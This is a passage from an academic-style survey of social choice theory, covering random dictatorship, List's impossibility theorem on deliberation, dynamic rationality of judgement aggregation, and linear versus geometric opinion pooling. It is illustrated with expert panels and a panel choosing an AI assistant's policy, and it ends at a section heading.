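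Random dictatorship also protects people from being made worse off by persuading others. If Cleo adopts Ben's ranking, a probability of 1/*n* moves from Cleo's old favourite to Ben's. If Cleo moves only part of the way towards Ben's ranking but ends up with a new favourite, the probability still moves to an option Ben likes more, because Cleo reverses a preference between two options only to agree with Ben. In the committee of ten, the A supporter who won two converts under plurality voting changed the winner from B to C. Under random dictatorship, the same two conversions would raise A's probability of winning by 2/10.

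| Option | Chance before discussion | Chance after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 40% |

The persuader's favourite is now three times as likely to win, and their last choice is no more likely to win than before. The persuader also has no reason to regret the conversions after the draw. If the drawn ballot belongs to a convert, A wins instead of B. Otherwise, the conversions make no difference.

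Gibbard nevertheless calls the scheme "unattractive". Another of his examples is to draw two options at random and let the majority choose between them. This also treats members alike and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it can exclude an option that everyone ranks first. With three options, the chance of that is one in three. Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of schemes in which only one member's ballot counts and schemes in which only two fixed options can win.

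A corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein shows that, with at least three options, any strategy-proof lottery that never chooses an option everyone likes less than another is a mixture of dictatorships. If members must also count equally, each must have the same chance of being the dictator. However, NNRD is weaker than strategy-proofness, so these results don't rule out a more attractive lottery that only protects persuaders.

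The best objection to random dictatorship is that it never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first. Suppose Ada ranks *answer* first and *decline* last, Ben and Cleo rank them the other way round, and all three put *balance* in the middle. On a scale where each member's favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0, everyone values *balance* at 0.8. The lottery gives Ada an expected value of one third, and Ben and Cleo two thirds each. All three would be better off with *balance* for certain, but it has no chance of winning. Gibbard uses a case of this form to prove that any strategy-proof rule other than an outright dictatorship will sometimes produce a lottery that everyone would exchange for another.

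This is a serious drawback for a group that deliberates, because discussion is good at finding an acceptable second choice. Ben convinced Cleo that *balance* was better than *answer*, but Cleo still ranked *decline* first. Under random dictatorship, each policy would therefore have kept its one-in-three chance.

Another worry is that the draw may pick someone with terrible judgement. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the philosopher David Estlund considers a procedure he calls "Queen for a Day", in which a randomly chosen citizen makes each decision after public deliberation. He notes that a few evil voters are no threat under majority rule but would occasionally get to decide under this procedure. So would a few people of exceptional moral insight, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

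Estlund knows of no strong moral argument for ordinary voting over Queen for a Day. A voter in a large election almost never casts the deciding vote, while Queen for a Day gives everyone an equal chance of deciding and guarantees that somebody will. Ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence filled some offices by lot, and people have often regarded that as democratic. He is more critical of a coin flip between the options that have any support after deliberation. It may be perfectly fair, but its result doesn't depend on how many people each option has convinced.

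On Estlund's view, voting might differ from a random draw in how often it gets the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. If members judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is right more often than a single member. If each is right 60% of the time, so is a randomly chosen member, but a majority vote among three members is right 65% of the time, among eleven 75%, and among 101 about 98%. This would be a strong reason to prefer voting, but Estlund declines to rely on it because many decisions involve more than two options, and it is unclear how much voters can influence one another before they stop being independent in the required sense.

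Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, also defends drawing a single vote. He argues that this is democratic and egalitarian because everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome, and that majority rule needs a separate justification. Amar (1984), who was concerned with minorities that systematically lose out, is more cautious and considers lottery voting workable only for choosing representatives, who then decide policy. There is good reason for this distinction. If a tenth of the voters in each of a hundred districts support a party, separate draws will give it about ten seats, whereas a single draw on a national policy gives that tenth either everything or nothing. A panel that makes many small decisions is more like the hundred districts than a panel that makes one large decision.

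People may also refuse to accept the method. In several experiments reported in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), participants agreed that no decisive argument favoured either alternative but still strongly opposed tossing a coin. They objected most in matters of life and death, and more to physical devices such as coins than to the abstract idea of a random choice. A coin toss gives every option the same chance, so people might object less to a draw that gives better-supported options a higher chance, but a panel would still have to tell those affected that it had made its decision by lot.

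All these guarantees assume that members have no ties in their rankings. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that once members may be indifferent between options, no extension of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker form of strategy-proofness. A panel could ask members to break their own ties, but some rankings would then include preferences that the members don't have.

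### Keeping an ordinary rule and accepting the failures

The remaining option is to keep a familiar rule, such as plurality voting or the Borda count, and accept that it will sometimes leave persuaders worse off. One defence is that people who argue for what they think is right need no reward for it. Estlund's list of conditions that might help deliberation reach good decisions includes that participants "sincerely address questions of justice, not of interest group advantage". Such people would keep arguing even under a rule that sometimes left them worse off.

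But Adachi and colleagues' incentive argument does not depend on selfishness. If the supporter of A on the committee of ten sincerely believes that A is the most just option and C the least, and can foresee that speaking up will make C win, their concern for justice gives them a reason to keep quiet. They might feel that they owe their colleagues an honest argument regardless of how it affects the vote. That is a respectable view, but it requires people to help bring about what they regard as the worst outcome.

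A better defence is that a decision shouldn't be judged by whether it pleases the person who changed people's minds. If Estlund is right that a procedure's authority rests partly on its tendency to find the correct answer, it should be judged by whether the outcome improved. But this defence works only when the persuader is wrong. If A really is best and C worst, the committee became better informed and made a worse choice. A group that expects discussion to bring its members closer to the truth more often than not should expect these failures to do more harm than good.

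The importance of the incentive argument also depends on whether people would speak honestly under a rule that satisfied NNRD. Odora (2021), in *Deliberation and Voting*, studies voters whose interests partly conflict and who can share information about the facts before they vote. In a large enough electorate, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule, because at least one voter would do better by being untruthful if the others were honest. So protecting persuaders would not be enough to secure honest discussion in a national election. There is more to gain from protecting them in a small committee, where this result need not apply and members can foresee the effects of their arguments.

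Nobody seems to have measured how often common rules violate NNRD after real deliberation. The closest evidence is Keskin and colleagues' study of French presidential elections, which covers only one kind of failure under one rule. The committee of ten gives some idea of how the risk depends on the rule. One member ranks the options A, B, C, five rank them B, A, C, and four rank them C, B, A. The table shows what happens when the first member persuades between none and all of the five.

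| Converts | Plurality winner | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | B |
| 1 | B and C tie | B |
| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | A and C tie | B |
| 4 | A | A and B tie |
| 5 | A | A |

Suppose the persuader thinks that any number of converts from one to five is equally likely, and that a coin toss breaks ties. Under plurality voting, speaking up gives A a 50% chance of winning, C 40% and B 10%, while silence guarantees that B wins. If the persuader values A at 1 and C at 0, speaking is worthwhile only if they value B at less than 5/9, so someone who considers B nearly as good as A should say nothing. Under the Borda count, they can speak freely, because C can't win however many people they convince.

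The Borda count fails in other ways. In this group of seven, the member who ranks the options A, B, C persuades two colleagues to adopt that ranking.

| Ranking | Members before discussion | Members after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 4 |
| Borda winner | B | C |

With two points for a first place and one for a second, B leads C by 9 to 8 before the discussion, and A has 4. Afterwards C has 8, B has 7 and A has 6. The only persuader has moved the outcome from their second choice to their last, which violates NNRD. Plurality voting would have chosen C both times, since four of the seven rank it first throughout. A defender of majority rule could therefore argue that the Borda count was wrong before the discussion, when it did not choose the majority's favourite, and that the persuader only lost an advantage they should never have had.

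## Can people revise connected judgements one proposition at a time?

The axiom NNRD concerns how a voting rule responds once people have changed their minds. But when the propositions are logically connected, the change of mind can itself go wrong. In *Group deliberation and the transformation of judgments* (2007; journal version 2011), List proved that if members revise their views on each proposition separately, a few seemingly mild requirements together imply that nobody ever changes their mind about anything.

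The theorem is about *judgement transformation functions*, which take the members' judgement sets before a discussion and return their judgement sets after it. The members need not end up agreeing. The definition covers indoctrination and the blind imitation of a charismatic leader as well as reasoned debate.

In a simple example, every member defers to the majority on each proposition. The case of the three climate experts shows why this can fail. Proposition *a* is that emissions are above a certain threshold, and *b* is that the temperature will rise by a certain amount.

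| | a | if a then b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 before | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Expert 2 before | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Expert 3 before | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Every expert after | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each expert now believes that emissions are above the threshold, that such emissions will cause the temperature rise, and that the rise will not happen.

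A higher threshold prevents this contradiction. If members adopt only what more than two thirds of them accepted beforehand, an expert can end up with these three judgements only if fewer than a third of the panel rejected each one. Somebody would then have held all three from the start. But members may fail to draw obvious conclusions. If a fourth expert joins and shares expert 1's views, three of the four accept *a*, three accept *if a then b*, and the panel splits evenly on *b*. Everyone then accepts both premises but has no view on the conclusion. List points out that only requiring unanimity can generally prevent this, and that members would then have no view on anything they disagreed about.

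### Five conditions and a theorem

List asks for five things:

- *Universal domain*: the function accepts every profile in which each member's judgement set is consistent and complete.
- *Rational co-domain*: in the profile that the function returns, each member's judgement set is again consistent and complete.
- *Consensus preservation*: if all members hold the same judgement set, they all keep it.
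- *Minimal relevance*: for each member, there are at least two starting profiles that differ only in that member's judgement set and that leave the member with different judgement sets afterwards.
- *Independence*: what a member thinks about a proposition after the discussion depends only on what everyone thought about that proposition before it. *Systematicity* adds that the dependence is the same for every proposition.

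Consensus preservation is undemanding because it applies only when members agree about the whole agenda. Two people who accept a proposition for incompatible reasons may still both drop it when they discover the conflict. Minimal relevance is also undemanding, since it excludes only people whose earlier views never affect their later ones.

The agenda must also meet two conditions. First, it must contain a set of three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although removing any one of them leaves propositions that can. Second, it must not be an agenda whose propositions use only "not" and "if and only if" as logical connectives, or one with the same structure as such an agenda. For any agenda that meets both conditions, the only transformation function that satisfies systematicity and the other four conditions is the identity function, which returns every profile unchanged.

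On some agendas, this result holds with independence in place of full systematicity. In these agendas, a chain of deductions leads from any proposition to any other, and each step may use other propositions from the agenda as premises. Rankings of three or more options meet this condition, but the climate agenda does not.

List gives no example of what independence alone would allow the climate experts to do, but here is one. After the discussion, every expert accepts *b* if anyone accepted it before, accepts *if a then b* if anyone did, and accepts *a* only if everyone did. Nobody can end up accepting *a* and *if a then b* but rejecting *b*, because someone would have to have held that same inconsistent combination at the start. The other inconsistent combinations can be ruled out in a similar way. This process satisfies every condition except systematicity, but it is unattractive, because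 all three experts would come to expect a temperature rise that two of them had doubted and to deny the high emissions that two of them had accepted.

The same problem arises for rankings. Suppose Cleo, on the panel choosing a policy for the AI assistant, always adopts Ben's view on whether *answer* is better than *balance*, but never changes sides on the other two pairs. With the rankings they actually held, this works, and Cleo moves from *decline, answer, balance* to *decline, balance, answer*. But if Cleo had started with *balance, decline, answer*, and Ben had preferred *answer* to *balance*, Cleo would have ended up with a cycle, preferring *answer* to *balance*, *balance* to *decline* and *decline* to *answer*. The theorem shows that every such habit either fails at some profile or violates another of the conditions. With only two options the problem disappears, and deferring to the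 majority satisfies all five conditions, as List notes in a later review.

### Why each member follows only themselves

The proof treats each member's change of mind as an aggregation problem. A member hears everyone's judgements, including their own, and forms a single judgement set, which is formally the same task as combining a group's judgements into a verdict. Universal domain, rational co-domain, consensus preservation and systematicity (or independence) carry over directly. Dietrich and List proved, as did Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, that any aggregation method with these properties is a dictatorship.

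Each member therefore always copies the judgement set of one fixed person, whom List calls the member's *opinion leader*. If that leader were somebody else, the member's own earlier views would never matter, which would violate minimal relevance. So each member is their own opinion leader, and nobody changes their mind.

The climate agenda is simple enough to show how the dictator arises. A set of experts is decisive for a proposition if expert 1 accepts it after deliberation whenever exactly those experts accepted it before. By systematicity, the same sets are decisive for every proposition. Consensus preservation makes the whole panel decisive.

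1. For any set of experts, either that set or the set of all the others is decisive, but not both. If the set accepts a proposition, the others accept its negation, and expert 1 must end up with exactly one of the two.
2. Adding people to a decisive set C leaves it decisive. Suppose a larger set D were not. Then everyone outside D would form a decisive set. Let C accept *a*, let those outside D accept *not b*, and let everyone accept *if a then b*. Each person's views are consistent, but expert 1 would end up with all three judgements.
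3. If C and D are both decisive, so are the people who belong to both. Otherwise everyone else would be decisive. Let exactly C accept *a*, let everyone except those in C but not D accept *if a then b*, and let everyone who is not in both sets accept *not b*. Again each person is consistent and expert 1 is not.
4. So the people who belong to every decisive set are themselves a decisive set. There must be at least one, because the empty set is not decisive. If there were two, step 1 would make either one of them alone, or everyone except that one, decisive. Either way, somebody would fail to belong to every decisive set after all. There is therefore exactly one such person, and expert 1 always follows them.

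### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Deference to the majority works if members' initial views are similar enough. List gives an example in which five people stand in a row so that, on each proposition, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
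| if a then b | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| b | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |

Every majority includes person 3, who stands in the middle, so those who defer to the majority take on person 3's consistent views. But this solution gives up universal domain, and List objects that groups often talk because their views differ too much. Requiring similar views beforehand seems to defeat the purpose of talking.

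Members could instead suspend judgement on some propositions, as long as they stay consistent and accept whatever on the agenda follows from what they accept. This weakens rational co-domain but allows only one kind of process. Each member has a fixed peer group, which includes the member, and keeps only the judgements that the whole group shared, so discussion can remove beliefs but not add them. If expert 1's only other peer were expert 2, expert 1 would keep *a* and drop the rest. If all three experts were peers, they would be left with no views.

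Giving up consensus preservation achieves little, because the theorem holds without it on agendas with slightly richer connections. Giving up minimal relevance lets members follow opinion leaders. Following a leader may be sensible if the leader knows far more about the whole agenda, but it can also represent propaganda or a group that has split into camps. Nor does it necessarily bring people closer together. If the three experts sat at a round table and each adopted the views of the neighbour on their right, the judgement sets would move round the table and return to their original holders after three rounds.

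### Revising whole webs of propositions

That leaves independence (or systematicity), which List thinks is the most plausible condition to give up. Members could defer to the majority on a few premises and work out the other propositions from them. More generally, they could take the propositions in some order of priority and defer to the majority on each one, unless this contradicted their earlier judgements, in which case they would accept what followed from those judgements. On the climate panel, the result depends on the order in which members take the propositions.

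| Order | a | if a then b | b | Whose views these are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a; if a then b; b | accepts | accepts | accepts | Expert 1's |
| a; b; if a then b | accepts | rejects | rejects | Expert 2's |
| if a then b; b; a | rejects | accepts | rejects | Expert 3's |

Someone who can set the order in which the whole panel considers the propositions can therefore choose whose views will prevail. If the experts choose their own orders, they may not change their views at all, because each expert agrees with the majority on two propositions, and an expert who considers those two first will keep all their original views.

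List's more original proposal is the *constrained minimal revision function*, which has two stages. First, the group's starting views determine which judgement sets members can reasonably hold after the discussion. Then each member who holds a different set adopts the nearest reasonable one, for example the one that requires changing the fewest judgements.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo regard a ranking as reasonable if it is single-peaked along a common line, and they choose a line that fits as many of their starting rankings as possible. Every line fits two of the three, so suppose they choose the one with *balance* in the middle, which fits Ada and Ben. Cleo ranks *balance* last and has to move. The nearest ranking that fits is *decline, balance, answer*, the same ranking Ben's argument led Cleo to in the original example. This process violates independence, because if Cleo had ranked *decline*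 last instead of first, while still preferring *answer* to *balance*, Cleo would not have had to change sides on that pair.

List calls processes of this kind holistic, by analogy with the Duhem-Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which holds that scientists can test a proposition only together with a web of related ones. List denies that the need for holism follows trivially from the logical connections. Deferring to the majority isn't holistic, yet the five people in a row can change their minds this way and remain consistent.

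### What members can gain by misreporting

Without independence, members may be able to influence one another by misrepresenting their views. A process is manipulable if a member can, by lying, get someone to agree with them on a proposition when the two would have disagreed had the member been honest. List adapts results on aggregation to show that a process rules out manipulation only if it satisfies independence and *monotonicity*, which means that extra support for a proposition never makes anyone stop accepting it.

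Suppose the climate experts consider the propositions in the order *a*, *if a then b*, *b*. If everyone is honest, they will all end up accepting *b*, which expert 2 initially rejects. Expert 2 can prevent this by claiming to reject *a*. To appear consistent, expert 2 must also claim to accept *if a then b*, because in standard logic this conditional is true whenever *a* is false. A majority then rejects both *a* and *b*, and the other experts will come to reject them too.

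By lying, expert 2 gains the colleagues' agreement about the temperature but loses the agreement about emissions that honesty would have brought. The colleagues disagree with expert 2 about the conditional in either case. The lie therefore makes sense only for someone who cares more about *b* than about *a*. In a later review, List accordingly treats the seriousness of manipulation as an empirical question that depends on people's motives and dispositions.

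*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the link between manipulation and independence to numerical estimates. In its example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output (GDP), which is the product of the first two.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
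| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Taking the median of each column is not manipulable, because nobody can pull a median towards their true estimate by misreporting it. But the three medians are inconsistent, since 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion. Dietrich and List prove that when an agenda connects three or more variables, no non-manipulable method can at once accept every consistent profile, always return consistent estimates, treat members alike and be neutral between any two sets of estimates that divide the group.

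Their theorem is about a group's verdict, and it is harder to apply to discussion than the theorem on dictatorship because it assumes that all members count equally. But someone revising their own estimates may reasonably give them more weight than other people's.

### Reaching agreement step by step

A transformation function specifies members' judgements before and after deliberation, but not the steps in between. *Iterative Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik and Jamroga, 2016) describes a procedure for those steps. Members announce their judgement sets, then repeatedly make small changes that reduce their total distance from everyone else's, until they all agree or nobody can get any closer.

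The result depends on whether members may change several judgements at once. If they may change only one at a time, no one on the climate panel changes their views. Expert 2 accepts *a* and rejects the other two propositions, and changing any one of these judgements alone would make the set inconsistent. The other two experts have no single change that would bring them closer to their colleagues overall. If members may change several judgements at once, provided that no consistent compromise lies between the old set and the new one, experts 1 and 3 both adopt expert 2's views in a single step. Expert 1, for example, gives up *if a then b* and *b* together.

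Each step of the procedure is a transformation function in List's sense, and it avoids the theorem by giving up independence. The single-change version also gives up universal domain. If members may jump to any consistent judgement set, an odd-sized group is certain to agree eventually, but only on a set that somebody held at the start. With smaller moves, members can also reach new compromises, but Slavkovik and Jamroga can guarantee agreement only for certain profiles. An even-sized group may split into two halves that keep swapping views forever.

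*Liquid Democracy* (2016) considers people who copy the opinions of those they trust, issue by issue. If expert 3 trusted only expert 2, and only on emissions, expert 3 would come to accept *a* while still accepting *if a then b* and rejecting *b*. In a variant, people copy opinions only when the result is consistent. Expert 3 then stays rational but does not come to accept *a*, though they would have if they had already accepted *b*. This safeguard, too, violates independence, because expert 3's revised judgement on *a* depends on their judgement on *b*.

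### What the theorem implies for real discussions

The *unchanging minds hypothesis* is the political theorist Gerry Mackie's observation that "public deliberation on a pending item seldom seems to change anyone's mind". His explanation is that attitudes form a network, so the effects of persuasion tend to be delayed, indirect or disguised. List's theorem confirms the hypothesis for discussions that satisfy the five conditions, but such discussions are probably rare. In a later review, List calls the claim that people don't change their minds too pessimistic, citing Deliberative Polls in which they did.

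List values the theorem for showing which conditions a discussion can satisfy together if it is to change minds, and does not present it as a refutation of deliberative democracy. This modest reading seems right, because independence is a much stronger requirement than it may sound. A committee that works through its agenda item by item violates independence if members draw inferences from their conclusions about earlier items. The theorem rules out a discussion in which members never draw such inferences.

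The theorem also doesn't show how often violating one of the conditions will cause problems. The climate agenda has four consistent judgement sets. If three experts each started with one of these at random, deferring to the majority would make them inconsistent in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. Real opinions are not random, so this is only a rough guide. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) studies the same issue with a model in which agents revise logically connected beliefs after hearing from others whose views are close enough to their own.

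Using a transformation function at all assumes that people's judgements before a discussion fully determine their judgements after it. List questions this assumption in a review. Later judgements may also depend on chance and on the information and reasons that people bring. Two panels could start with identical judgements and finish with different ones because an expert on one of them had better measurements. List warns that adding such information to the model does not automatically avoid the impossibility. For example, if the experts' reasons became further propositions on the agenda, the theorem could apply to the larger agenda too. Independence would be even harder to defend there, since it would prevent the experts' views about the reasons from affecting their views about the conclusions.

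## Can a group's judgement be updated in step with its members' judgements?

List's theorem concerns people who revise their views after hearing one another's. Members may also learn something from outside the group, such as a new measurement. In *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2024) call a rule *dynamically rational* if revising the group's verdict directly always gives the same result as combining the members' revised judgements.

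Majority voting fails this test. Suppose another climate panel, with experts 4, 5 and 6, votes on the same three propositions. Everyone then learns that *if a then b* is true, so emissions above the threshold will cause the temperature rise.

| | a | if a then b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 before | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Expert 5 before | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Expert 6 before | rejects | accepts | rejects |
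| Majority before | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Expert 4 after | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Expert 5 after | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Expert 6 after | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority after | rejects | accepts | accepts |

The news surprises only expert 4, who is still sure that emissions are high and so now expects the temperature to rise. This gives *b* a second vote, and the panel forecasts the rise. But the panel had already accepted *if a then b*, so revising its old verdict directly would have changed nothing, and it would still reject *b*. (If expert 4 had given up *a* instead, both routes would have led to the same verdict.) Every judgement set in the table, including the panel's, is consistent, so this problem is different from the discursive dilemma.

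The difference gives power to whoever controls when the finding is released. Someone who wants the panel to forecast a rise would release it before the vote, and someone who doesn't would hold it back until afterwards.

### The theorem

A *revision operator* is a function that takes a judgement set and a newly learnt proposition from the agenda, and returns a revised judgement set. The members and the group all use the same one. Dietrich and List ask three things of it:

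- *Success*: the revised set contains the learnt proposition.
- *Conservativeness*: learning something one already accepts changes nothing.
- *Rationality preservation*: a complete and consistent judgement set stays complete and consistent, unless the learnt proposition is a contradiction.

For example, people could adopt the nearest complete and consistent judgement set that contains the new proposition, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Success and conservativeness are weak requirements by the standards of the usual theory of belief revision. Rationality preservation is stronger, because the usual theory lets people suspend judgement on some matters when they learn something surprising.

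The aggregation rule has to satisfy universal domain and systematicity, as in List and Pettit's theorem, monotonicity (extra support never makes the group drop a proposition) and two further conditions:

- *Non-imposition*: the group's verdict is not the same whatever the members think.
- *Non-oligarchy*: there is no fixed set of members such that the group always accepts exactly what all of them accept. This excludes dictatorship, and also a rule that accepts only what everyone accepts.

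Majority voting meets all five conditions. The theorem applies to any agenda that contains an inconsistent set of the kind behind the discursive dilemma, such as *a*, *if a then b* and *not b*. On such an agenda, no aggregation rule that meets the five conditions is dynamically rational with respect to any revision operator that meets the other three. Requiring a three-quarters majority doesn't help, unless the group is so small that this means unanimity. Allowing the group's judgements to be inconsistent doesn't help either, because the theorem doesn't depend on their being consistent.

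The original climate panel illustrates the proof. A majority of two accepts each of *a*, *if a then b* and *not b*. Suppose everyone now learns *a*, which only expert 3 rejected.

1. Experts 1 and 2 already accept *a*, so they change nothing. If the panel revises its verdict directly, it changes nothing either, because the verdict already includes *a*.
2. Expert 3 has to accept *a*, and can stay consistent only by giving up *if a then b* or *not b*.
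3. Whichever of these expert 3 gives up now has one supporter instead of two, and the majority rejects it. A new vote therefore produces a different verdict from the one in step 1.

The general proof assigns these three roles to larger sets of people. Under systematicity and monotonicity, a rule amounts to a list of winning coalitions, which are sets of members whose support is enough to carry any proposition. The other conditions, together with dynamic rationality, guarantee two different winning coalitions, C and D, that overlap and that would each stop winning if they lost a single member. Everyone outside C takes the role of expert 3, rejecting *a* at first and giving up one of the other two propositions on learning it. Members of C who are not in D reject that proposition from the start, and members of both coalitions reject the remaining one. At first everyone in D supports the proposition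 that expert 3's group will give up, so it wins. After everyone learns *a*, only the members of both coalitions still support it. They are only part of C, which cannot lose a member and still win, so they cannot carry the proposition.

If the group's judgements must also be complete and consistent, then on nearly all such agendas only a dictatorship can satisfy universal domain, systematicity and dynamic rationality, even without rationality preservation.

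### Ways out of the theorem

Dropping any one of the conditions makes dynamic rationality possible for some agendas, but Dietrich and List admit that most of the resulting rules are contrived. Without non-imposition, the group can accept every proposition together with its negation, whatever its members think. Without monotonicity, it can sometimes accept exactly those propositions that an odd number of members accept. Without rationality preservation, people can suspend judgement whenever they learn something new. Dynamic rationality then holds only because the aggregation rule isn't defined for incomplete judgement sets, so the requirement never applies.

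Giving up universal domain is more useful. Suppose the propositions on the agenda lie on a line from left to right, and each member accepts one unbroken stretch of that line. Majority voting then gives the median member's judgements. If everyone who learns something shifts their stretch as little as possible, the same person remains the median, and both routes give that person's revised views. The members' views must fit a pattern beforehand, as with List's five people in a row.

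Of the ways to avoid the impossibility, Dietrich and List take most seriously giving up systematicity, with the group voting only on the premises and deducing the rest. Members revise in the same way, first adjusting their premises and then deducing what follows. If the original climate panel uses this method with *a* and *if a then b* as its premises, expert 3 comes to accept both premises and *b* on learning *a*. The panel already accepts all three, and its verdict is the same whether it revises directly or votes again.

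The drawback is that people learn in an odd way. If thermometers show that the temperature has already risen, people who build all their views from the premises need not accept *b*. Expert 5 already accepts *b* and *if a then b*, but not *a*. On being told *if a then b*, this expert would stop believing *b*, because it doesn't follow from the expert's premises. Dietrich and List leave open how serious this drawback is and whether any compelling rule satisfies every condition except systematicity.

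A group could instead give up dynamic rationality and combine its members' judgements only once. "First talk, then vote" does this by waiting until the information has arrived. The group could also vote at the start and then revise only its own verdict, ignoring later changes in its members' judgements. Dietrich and List object that information may keep arriving, so there is no natural moment to vote. This objection is strong for a standing panel that publishes regular updates, but weaker for a panel that makes one decision by a fixed date, provided that nobody with a stake in the result can move the date or withhold information.

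### The same problem with probabilities

When members give probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting propositions, the parallel condition is *external Bayesianity*. It requires that when everyone learns the same evidence, pooling the updated probabilities gives the same result as updating the pooled ones. The statistician Albert Madansky proposed it in the 1960s. According to RAND's summary of *Externally Bayesian Groups*, the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian, someone who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule.

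Suppose two members give a claim probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and both then learn evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies each member's odds by four, so member 1's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 and member 2's from 4:1 to 16:1.

| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Member 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
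| Average of the probabilities | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Before the update, averaging the members' probabilities or their log-odds gives the group a probability of 0.50. Updating that figure directly gives 0.80. Averaging the members' updated log-odds also gives 0.80, but averaging their updated probabilities gives 0.72.

Averaging probabilities, with a fixed weight for each member, is *linear pooling*. Averaging log-odds is the simplest case of *geometric pooling*, which also works with more than two possibilities. For each possible state of the world, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1. The weights also add up to 1.

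*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives a short proof that geometric pooling produces the same result whether the group pools or updates first. Let L be the likelihood of the evidence in a given state. Updating multiplies each member's probability for that state by L, before rescaling. Geometric pooling raises each of these factors to the member's weight and multiplies the results, which gives L because the weights sum to 1. The pooled probability therefore changes by the same factor as if the group had updated it directly. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, no other formula satisfies external Bayesianity.

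A similar question of order arises when developers train an AI system on one group's feedback and then on another's. According to *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), the training method direct preference optimisation can treat successive groups' preferences as evidence in a Bayesian way, but Nash learning from human feedback cannot.

### In defence of averaging

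Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, think it may be harmless that the result of linear pooling depends on whether the group pools before or after updating. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who expected the win has the better track record and arguably deserves more weight from then on.

Member 2 considered the evidence about twice as likely as member 1 did, in a ratio of 3.4 to 1.6. If the group changes the members' weights from one half each to 0.68 for member 2 and 0.32 for member 1, which matches that ratio, the weighted average of their updated probabilities becomes 0.80. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave a general formula for these weights. But the weights depend on what the members thought before the evidence arrived, so the group can no longer work out its view from their current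 opinions alone.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that those earlier opinions can matter. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while another is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so the first becomes certain that it is mild. Averaging their opinions now gives a severe outbreak a probability of 50%. If the group had averaged first and then updated, the figure would have been 91%, because the first expert had thought any outbreak unlikely. Someone who sees only the updated opinions can't tell that the news counts against the first expert. Geometric pooling doesn't work in this case, because at least one expert gives each possibility a probability of zero, so the products are all zero and can't be rescaled.

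Yang therefore proposes requiring the two orders to agree only when the members had agreed on how likely the news was. Given two further conditions about respecting unanimity, the rules that satisfy this weaker requirement are exactly the linear ones. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that linear pooling also works for a series of discoveries, as long as everyone starts with the same probabilities for all the propositions they might learn. In its example, three people all give a 70% chance that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions, but disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. If they learn that the strain is real, both orders give a probability of two thirds that new policies are needed. The guarantee covers groups that agree on how likely each possible discovery is, even if they disagree about what follows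 from it, but not groups that disagree about the likely result of an experiment.

### What geometric pooling gives up

Under linear pooling, the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. This is the counterpart of independence in judgement aggregation, and geometric pooling violates it. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two forecasters who each give rain a 50% chance. One gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses these. Geometric pooling over the three possibilities gives "no rain" a probability of about 0.51, though both forecasters gave it 0.50. If the group had distinguished only between rain and no rain, geometric pooling would have given 0.50.

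Geometric pooling protects a group from people who control the timing of news, but not from people who control how finely it divides the possibilities. Linear pooling protects it from the second group but not the first. With three or more possible states, no rule avoids both problems while respecting unanimity and avoiding dictatorship, because linear pooling is the only method that satisfies the counterpart of independence and preserves unanimous opinions, and it is externally Bayesian only if one member has all the weight.

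Geometric pooling also lets any member with positive weight veto a possibility. If one of a hundred experts gives a possibility a probability of zero, so does the group, and no later evidence can raise that probability. A panel would have to ask its members never to assign a probability of zero, or check for any who do.

A group can avoid choosing between the two methods by reporting a range. The two members with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 could report a range of 0.2 to 0.8. After the evidence, the range is 0.50 to 0.94, whether the group updates before or after combining its members' probabilities. But a range that wide may not determine what the group should do.

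### When members learn different things

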